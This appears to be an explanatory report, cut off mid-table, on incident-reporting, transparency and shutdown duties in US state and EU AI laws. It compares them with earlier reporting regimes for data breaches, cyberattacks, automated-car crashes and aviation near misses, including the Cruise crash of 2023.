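# Transparency and incident-response requirements in AI laws

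## What the laws ask for when an AI system fails

Transparency and incident-response requirements are legal duties on companies that build or run AI systems. They concern serious failures, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or attacks a computer network without instructions to do so. Lawmakers have written four kinds of duty: a company may have to publish how it manages these risks, notify a public authority when something goes wrong, respond to the incident (contain it, repair the damage and look for the cause), and be able to shut the system down.

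In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks), Wei and Heim found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September with SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York's reporting clause takes effect on January 1, 2027.

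The state laws cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, gives the threshold as more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, so developers run many thousands of chips at once.

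Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, for instance to write code or run experiments, before a public release or without one. A failure during internal use may go unnoticed outside the company. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it run commands, open web pages and send messages over many steps with little supervision.

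### Sharing, reporting and response

Notifying an authority is easy to confuse with other ways of sharing information about a danger. The clearest definitions are in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among developers, which researchers and governments can join. It starts before anything has gone wrong and depends on trust. Incident reporting starts when a specific event meets a set definition, and the information generally goes one way, from the company to an authority. Incident response means containing the incident and recovering from it, and the developer's own engineers, lawyers and security staff do most of this work.

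If a developer discovers a prompt that defeats its model's safeguards, warning other developers counts as sharing. If someone has already used the prompt to cause deaths, telling the state counts as reporting, while blocking that person's account and repairing the safeguards count as response.

The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. The brief warns lawmakers that companies will share less if joining a sharing forum exposes them to reporting duties, and that a duty to report does not give an agency people who can act on the reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a scheme for rating AI governance, includes a useful check on the second point. One of its criteria is whether officials have published records, since 2024, of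 receiving or handling specific AI incidents.

### The parts of a reporting clause

A duty to report AI incidents has several parts, and a missing part can make the others ineffective. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for four parts: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. They covered twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found 27 provisions that require or recommend incident reports. Nineteen of these set no consequence for not reporting, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence.

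The reporting clause in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) is more complete than most. It requires the company that trained the frontier model to report incidents and allows any member of the public to report them too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the same split across industries, with reporting usually mandatory for businesses and voluntary for users. Under other laws, the duty can fall on a bank or an online platform that uses someone else's model.

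The choice matters because knowledge of a failure is scattered. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. An AI user may likewise complain to the maker of an app, who has no duty to pass the complaint on. Schwab and colleagues found that every duty in their sample covers only what one company or body controls, so nobody has to report a fault that appears in several developers' models.

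The state laws use the term "critical safety incident", the EU AI Act uses "serious incident", and the definitions differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found no agreement even on whether an incident requires actual harm. The definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires it. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also accepts near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

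Rules that require harm before an incident must be reported can miss serious incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used ten incidents, with variations, to test eight criteria for deciding which incidents need international attention. They point out that a developer may see a model help a user with a biological weapon, or see its weights leave the company's servers, but never see the harm that follows elsewhere. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

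Harm can also build up from events that look minor one at a time. When abuse of the chatbot Grok peaked, users generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues argue that each image alone might rate as low or moderate in severity. EU rules already require financial firms to group computer incidents that share a root cause. Because the ten cases were hand-picked, they show how a statute could miss something but not how often it would.

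The lack of near-miss reports is probably the larger loss. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, which nobody yet knows, most of the evidence would go unreported under a duty that covers only harm. The Frontier Model Forum would still leave near misses to voluntary sharing. This preference is unsurprising, since the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, but Wei and Heim's review of nine industries gives it some support. They found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary and that specialists agree these systems should not punish the people who report.

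The event that starts a reporting deadline, its trigger, can matter as much as the number of hours allowed. New York's 72 hours run "from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. If the clock starts at a determination, a company can delay it by investigating longer. A reasonable-belief trigger prevents this, because the clock starts once the company has the facts, even without a formal determination. The New York text joins the two triggers with "or" and does not specify which applies when they fall on different days. The European Commission's *Article 73* has a different trigger for high-risk AI systems, a causal link between the system and the incident or the reasonable likelihood of one, and an outer limit of 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident.

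Reporting deadlines range from six hours, in Indian cybersecurity guidelines, to 15 days. Some texts require notice only "promptly" or "without undue delay", which leaves the first few days to the company's judgement. Schwab and colleagues argue that nobody can breach a duty with no stated period, but that seems too strong, since a regulator could surely call a year's delay undue. New York has a separate 24-hour deadline for notifying the police or another suitable authority of incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

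The Frontier Model Forum warns that requiring the findings of a finished investigation by a short deadline will produce premature and unreliable reports. Drafters can address this by letting developers report in stages. In New York, a developer may amend its first report later. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI submit a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is over, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

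Who receives the report affects how much companies will tell. US aviation workers report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and the aviation regulator cannot use those reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. Wei and Heim count more than two million reports since 1975. The railroad regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 companies took part. Sending reports to a body that cannot punish companies therefore does not guarantee candour. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave like airlines, because they compete hard and guard their technical data.

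New York's reporting form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. This information is enough to flag a failure but not to explain it. Signatories of the EU code must supply much more, including the chain of events, the model's part in it and an analysis of the root cause. Sidhu and colleagues attribute such differences to the unsettled question of whether a report should simply flag an event for investigators or contain the analysis itself.

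Incident reports filed in New York are exempt from the state's public-records law, though the office that receives them may share them with other agencies. From 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. Outsiders may therefore learn that incidents happened without learning whose models were involved.

The laws differ most in what they require after a report. The New York office must review developers' reports, but section 1422 itself does not require developers to investigate or correct the fault. The EU's rules for high-risk systems go further. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the company must investigate promptly and may not alter the system in ways that could affect the analysis without informing the authorities, who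 can order measures within seven days of the report. Penalties can apply to not reporting or to the underlying failure, and a company that risks a fine only for not reporting has a good reason to report.

### Disclosure duties and prescriptive standards

Most clauses fall somewhere between disclosure duties and prescriptive standards. A disclosure duty requires a company only to publish or report what it does, while a prescriptive standard specifies what it must do.

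| Sample clause | What the law fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe your incident procedure" | A public description | What the procedure contains |
| "Have an incident procedure" | The existence of a procedure | What it contains and whether outsiders see it |
| "Report within 72 hours" | The report and its deadline | Whether an event meets the definition, at least at first |
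| "Be able to stop the model" | A technical capability | How to build it and, often, when to use it |

California requires large developers to publish how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A developer could satisfy that part with a plan that has little detail. But the same sentence requires it to "implement" and "comply with" whatever it publishes, so the plan becomes binding. The 72-hour report combines a disclosure duty with a prescribed deadline.

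Shutdown clauses leave a lot open, even though they look like the purest prescriptive standards. *SB 1047*, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" and to describe the conditions under which they would use it. The bill mostly left the decision to shut down with the company. Full shutdown meant stopping the training and operation of a model and all its derivatives that the developer controls, so a copy on someone else's servers fell outside it. The European Commission's *Article 14* has a comparable clause for high-risk systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is for. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but the clause doesn't list the situations in which they should do so.

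Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) centres on whether disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risks. The main dispute over these statutes is how much the law should specify and how much it should leave to developers.

### Reasons and costs

The most prominent reason for requiring incident reports in the California legislature's findings is early warning, so that officials hear of a danger while they can still act on it. Governments also want to hold companies accountable for harm they caused and to help other companies avoid the same failures. Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that requirements to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumers' identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became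 more careful.

Accountability and learning can conflict, though, because people who expect a fine describe their mistakes less freely. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both goals, and they suggest that governments may need separate channels for each.

Companies cite legal exposure most readily as a drawback of reporting. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, leaves open whether that will hold in practice. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits also sometimes keep fewer records, which leaves investigators with less to work from.

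Reports and published frameworks can also reveal trade secrets or show attackers where a system is weak. Legislators address this with confidentiality rules and permission to redact, which leave the public with less information.

Broad definitions can bring an agency too many reports, so that staff must read trivial cases before they find the serious ones. The Frontier Model Forum and Wei and Heim both want precise thresholds for that reason. Vague thresholds can also produce too few reports. When US rules left unclear which safety-defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled its vehicles for the same faults the regulator had identified.

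## Earlier reporting laws for data breaches, cyberattacks and automated cars

Lawmakers set 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for reporting data breaches and cyberattacks years before they set similar ones for AI. Since 2021, US carmakers have also had to report crashes that involve automated driving, at first within a day. The track record of these older rules gives some idea of what happens when companies must report their own failures quickly.

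### Data breaches and cyberattacks

California passed the first US data-breach notification law in 2002. It required companies to tell residents about stolen personal data "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", but set no fixed number of days until a 30-day limit took effect in 2026.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a company responsible for personal data to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible. If the company takes longer, it must explain why. It doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The notice covers what happened, roughly how many people and records are involved, the likely consequences and the remedy, and the company may supply these details in phases. Fines for breaking the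 notification rules can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The duty to report begins when a company becomes aware of a breach. Under European regulators' guidance, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and it may investigate briefly before reaching that point. A case against Twitter showed that such a law also needs to specify whose awareness counts. Staff at the US parent company recognised a possible breach on January 3, 2019, but the Irish subsidiary responsible for reporting it didn't hear about it until January 7. The subsidiary reported the breach the next day, but Ireland's regulator still fined the subsidiary €450,000, partly because it should have known sooner.

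The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 of these notices a day across Europe in the year to January 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting the duty to report to breaches that are likely to pose a high risk, and extending the deadline to 96 hours. The Commission apparently thought the original rule was producing too many reports of minor breaches.

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, splits the report into three stages:

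- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, the organisation sends an early warning. This covers only whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a first assessment of severity and impact, with technical traces of the attack if it has them.
- Within one month of that assessment, it sends a final report with the likely root cause and the remedies. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead and the final report later.

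This schedule largely avoids the problem of hurried conclusions because the first day's report requires almost none. An incident also counts as significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption, so an organisation cannot wait for damage before reporting it. NIS2 also requires the authority to give initial feedback within 24 hours of the early warning, where possible.

The United States has a comparable law that is not yet in effect. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 and left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Companies in critical sectors will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and then missed an October 2025 deadline to finish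 it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the final rule went to the White House on October 1, 2026 and was still pending on November 10.

Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope, less paperwork and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, lists triggers and record-keeping among the disputed points. The text of the final rule is not public, so nobody outside government knows how far CISA met these requests. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. A deadline in a statute can have no effect for years if an agency must first decide who it applies to.

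Since November 2026, CISA has asked people filling in its reporting form to describe attacks using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The agency expects this to help its staff recognise when separate reports describe parts of the same campaign.

Some of the best evidence on whether breach laws work comes from US states, and it mainly concerns which breaches companies must report. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, companies under these laws did not report thefts of such data even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. This evidence does not show whether a 72-hour reporting deadline works better than a one-week deadline.

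### Crash reports from automated cars

The first large mandatory incident-reporting regime for AI-driven products began in June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. Only companies named in the order have to report, and there were 106 of them in 2026.

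The order covers a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company still has to report it if the software handed control back to the driver just before the crash.

NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) sets an unusually strict trigger for reporting. The deadline runs from "notice", which means information from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts". A company cannot delay the deadline by investigating first, as it can to some extent under the GDPR.

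NHTSA has since relaxed the deadlines twice. In 2023 it gave companies five days to report crashes that involved only an air bag deployment or a tow-away, according to the law firm Buchalter's summary, *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, dropped the one-day report.

| | August 2021 version | 2025 version |
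|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day after notice, with an update on the tenth day | Five days after notice |
| What makes a crash serious | A death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, a tow-away, or the involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, but the vulnerable road user must have been struck, and tow-aways count only for automated driving systems |
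| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly report | Monthly report if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the car crashed alone or struck something |
| Months with nothing to report | Written confirmation | No report |
| Maximum penalty | $22,992 per violation per day, up to about $115 million | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million |

NHTSA wanted to reduce paperwork and concentrate on crashes that had led to investigations. It estimated in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its notice renewing the programme, that companies would spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319. It expected 9,574 reports and updates a year, at about two hours each.

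The form asks about the vehicle, the road, the crash scene and the events before and after impact. NHTSA publishes the data monthly. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three fields, which are among the most useful for understanding a crash: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative.

The order brought crashes to light. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the periods before and after it. NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance from 2016 to 2021, and recorded 522 crashes involving automation from July 2021 to May 2023. The comparison somewhat overstates the order's effect, because the bar for investigating a crash is much higher than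 the bar for reporting one, and the number of equipped cars was growing. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the reports also prompted an October 2024 investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas, which looked at whether the driving software detected when fog, glare or dust had impaired its view.

Late reports have been a recurring problem. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, according to the Reuters article *U.S. probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (Shepardson, 2025). The company had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, although the rules required them within one or five days of receiving notice of a crash. NHTSA followed up with formal questions that October in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

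Ford's case raises a harder problem for the design of NHTSA's order, because the reporting deadline doesn't start until a company hears about a crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer-research nonprofit, described two fatal crashes that involved Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford had programmes that collected data from its cars, but it had not designed them to send crash data. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to identify crashes as well as report them. NHTSA did not change its definition of notice.

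As a result, manufacturers with good monitoring may report more crashes and look more dangerous. NHTSA's web page for the programme, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns about this and several other flaws. Companies do not report how many cars they operate or how far those cars travel, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the data. Some crashes appear more than once, and companies have sometimes confused automated driving with driver assistance.

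First reports often contain little detail because companies must file before they know much. NHTSA nonetheless expects updates for only 9% of serious driver-assistance crashes and 4% of serious crashes involving automated driving systems. A report that is never updated may still be incomplete, because NHTSA's order requires companies to pass on relevant new information they receive but not to look for it.

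Several commenters asked NHTSA to require outside verification or reports of near misses. The agency refused both in 2026, arguing that verification would delay reports while evidence was fresh and that near-miss reports would add to the burden. It relies on police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to check whether companies are reporting what they should. It plans to turn the order, which expires after three years unless renewed, into a permanent regulation.

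### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, a safety feature meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. This automatic response made the incident worse, because the woman was trapped underneath and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

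Cruise met several regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Cruise's representatives planned to show a video of the crash rather than describe it. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and the representatives did not mention the dragging aloud.

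The 2023 version of NHTSA's order, then in force, still required one written report within a day of a crash this serious and another on the tenth day. Cruise filed both, but they also omitted the dragging.

The California DMV, which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, mainly on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The same day, the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise.

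The state could stop driverless cars only within California. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless fleet in every city, and in November it also took its cars with human safety drivers off public roads. It recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. The chief executive resigned that month, and in December Cruise dismissed about a quarter of its staff.

The fines came later and were small, totaling about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the Public Utilities Commission $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports and to accept at least two years of closer supervision. That November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December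 2024. Losing the permits almost certainly hurt the company far more than the fines.

Cruise knew the crucial fact within hours but omitted it from both its first report and a second scheduled one, so a shorter deadline would not have helped. Regulators discovered the omission because they could compare accounts with each other and demand the video. A company could easily mislead in the same way on an AI incident form that requires only a short description, unless the agency receiving it can also obtain logs and interview staff.

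California could stop Cruise's cars immediately because the company needed state permits to operate, though the state did so 22 days after the crash. NHTSA's reporting order gave the agency no power to stop the cars, and its usual route, a recall, takes longer. US state laws on frontier AI do not require developers to get a comparable permit. Cruise could also call in all its cars because it ran the whole fleet itself, whereas a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

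### Near misses and the choice of recipient

Cruise had to report because someone was hurt. Aviation also has a system for reporting events in which nobody was hurt, which grew out of a crash in December 1974. An airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no national channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

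The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards and handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to their regulator. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports before sharing them. A worker who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

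Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They reduced the design of a reporting system to seven choices. The crash-reporting order and the aviation system differ on almost all of them.

| Design choice | Crash-reporting order | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
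| Policy goal: learning or accountability | Mainly accountability, by finding defects | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Named companies, to their regulator | Aviation workers, to an agency that does not regulate them |
| Type of incident: safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety |
| How far the danger has developed | Harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary |
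| Identity of the reporter | Open | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Publication, investigation, possible recall | Warnings to the industry |

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses may outnumber accidents by as much as 300 to one, and some legislators want to add them to AI laws. The study does not settle whether reporting them should be compulsory. Many industries collect reports of near misses and accidents through the same channel, and a mandatory system is possible. Under NIS2, organisations may report near misses to the authorities voluntarily.

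Across the nine industries, mandatory company reports usually go to a regulator, which can investigate and punish. Reporting systems run by other agencies are usually meant for learning, because those agencies cannot impose penalties and reporters trust them more. A regulator may also have little incentive to ask for reports, since a long list of failures can make its own supervision look bad. Complaints from the public, however, seem to do more good when they go to a body that can act on them.

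The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) combines some of these advantages. It investigates accidents but cannot regulate, and it lets companies and outside experts take part. Companies have a reason to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

The aviation model is harder to copy than its reputation suggests. Some railway companies left NASA's rail version because they thought it was ineffective. Aviation also had advantages that AI lacks, including labour unions that help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. The FAA runs at least eight such programmes for different groups of workers, so a single confidential hotline for AI staff would copy only a small part of the system, though it might still be useful. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, and a trusted channel outside the company could have exposed it sooner,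 but nobody can know whether anyone would have used it.

### Combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

Dixon and Frase argue that no single reporting channel is enough. They recommend requiring companies to report specified incidents, letting organisations and professionals report others voluntarily, and giving the public, journalists and watchdog groups an easy way to report.

Their case for the mandatory part rests largely on evidence from hospitals. New York State's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals and runs a voluntary national system, received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The voluntary system covers only events that cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, but this narrower definition is unlikely to explain all of the sixty-fold difference. Another voluntary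 database had only 103 registered providers, while the United States had 6,129 hospitals.

New York also analysed its data on operations on the wrong patient or body part, then introduced new procedures in 2001. These errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but with numbers this small, the fall could easily be due to chance.

Public reports can reveal what companies miss or withhold, but the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which collect such reports, depend on volunteers and news coverage. They also classify harm differently, so researchers cannot easily combine their records. Dixon and Frase want one federal authority to set a minimum list of facts for every report, which agencies could adapt to their own industries. NHTSA already partly combines company and public reporting, since it requires crash reports and runs a public complaints portal.

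CSET also recommends an independent board to investigate significant AI incidents, as the NTSB does for transport accidents, and automatic collection of technical data. Aircraft recorders collect evidence regardless of what a company chooses to write down. An AI equivalent would need to log a model's inputs, outputs and actions. These logs could expose users' private conversations and developers' trade secrets, so a law would have to specify who may read them. The 2024 proposal leaves such details to later work.

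## The EU AI Act's stop functions and reporting deadlines, 2021 to 2026

The European Union regulates AI mostly through product-safety law, which also covers toys, lifts and medical devices. A company must meet safety requirements before it sells a product, monitor it afterwards, and fix or recall it if it proves dangerous. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed an AI law along these lines in April 2021. The final AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on August 1, 2024 and takes effect in stages.

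The Act has two sets of rules for serious failures. One covers high-risk AI systems, a category based mostly on a system's purpose. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists examples such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, credit scoring, and safety components in transport networks and surgical robots. The other set covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

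The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are more detailed than those for general-purpose models and require a stop function, but most of them do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, though the Act itself sets no reporting deadline in days for these models and does not require a stop function.

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system or model and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work, such as a hospital that buys diagnostic software. Providers from outside the EU must comply if they sell there, according to Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

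### Stopping a high-risk system

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The stop button or equivalent must bring the system "to a halt in a safe state". The 2021 proposal included the button but not the requirement for a safe halt.

The addition matters because stopping can be dangerous. A surgical robot that freezes mid-cut may do more damage than one that first withdraws its instruments. Cruise's taxi dragged a woman along a street while performing a manoeuvre that its designers considered safe. Article 14 does not define a safe state, so each provider must work out what it means for its own product.

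Article 14 also requires a stop function only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants overnight could reasonably argue that the tool doesn't need one, since a recruiter can ignore the ranking. The same article covers that case by requiring that overseers be able to disregard or override a system's output. They must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

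Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator.

The 2021 proposal would also have required deployers to interrupt use after any serious incident. The final text requires them only to report it, though such an incident will usually give them reason to suspect a continuing risk.

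Article 20 puts a broader duty on the provider. If it has reason to consider that its system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate". Withdrawal stops further sales. A recall applies to systems that customers already have, and can mean returning them, taking them out of service or disabling them. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the regulator.

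Providers choose among these measures themselves, at least at first. Article 20 does not require them to be able to switch off customers' copies remotely. A company that runs its software on its own servers can disable it for everyone within minutes, while one that installs it on a hospital's computers may need the hospital's help.

### Reporting a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system is serious if it causes one of four outcomes, even indirectly:

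- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights, such as the right not to face discrimination
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four are outcomes that have already happened, so the definition excludes near misses. The 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led" to such harm, but lawmakers removed those words before adopting the Act.

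Article 73 requires the provider to report an incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report immediately once it has established at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident. The normal outer limit is 15 days, counted from when the provider learns of the incident or, in some cases, from when the deployer does.

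If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was a cause, and within 10 days at most. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests in several countries. The 2021 proposal had a single 15-day limit.

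The outer limit prevents a provider from delaying its report by investigating slowly. But because the definition of a serious incident includes causation, a provider that knew about a death could argue that it was not aware of a serious incident until it knew that its system had contributed. A regulator would probably reject this argument if the provider had good reason to suspect its product, but the Act does not define awareness. It also does not explain when the deployer's awareness starts the reporting period. The fine against Twitter's Irish subsidiary depended on a similar question about whose knowledge counts.

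A provider may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline and a complete one later, for which Article 73 sets no date. The provider's investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect the analysis. This duty can conflict with safety, since a provider that finds a dangerous fault will want to fix it at once. The Act resolves the conflict reasonably well, because the provider must give notice first but need not wait for permission.

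The authority must take measures within seven days of a report. These can include a recall, a withdrawal or a ban on sales, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The authority must also tell the Commission immediately about any serious incident, whether or not it has acted. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must inform the public bodies that protect them, such as equality agencies. The reporting article in the 2021 proposal contained neither the provider's duty to investigate nor the seven-day deadline. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

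### The Commission's draft guidance

Several terms in the definition are vague or undefined, and companies have complained that this makes it hard to build a reporting process, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) came eight weeks late, on September 26, with comments open until November 7. At the end of May 2026, only the drafts were on the Commission's website, and no final version appears to have followed.

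The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) presents reporting as an early-warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns and as a way to hold providers (and to some extent users) accountable. The Commission also expects reporting to enable quick action and build public trust.

Under the draft guidance, a malfunction can include a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour, according to the law firm Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*.

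It treats causation equally broadly. The most detailed summary, the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, gives the example of a system that misreads a medical image, leading a doctor to make the wrong diagnosis. The provider would have to report this even though a person made the final decision, as long as the deployer was using the system for its intended purpose or in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

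This reading matters because people are supposed to oversee every high-risk system. If a human decision broke the causal link, providers could leave unreported most of the harm their systems contribute to. The drawback is that providers will have to investigate many cases in which the system played a small part.

The draft is stricter about how severe the harm must be:

| Outcome | What would count under the draft |
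|---|---|
| Harm to health | Life-threatening illness or injury, impairment (even temporary), a hospital stay or a longer one, chronic disease, serious psychological conditions |
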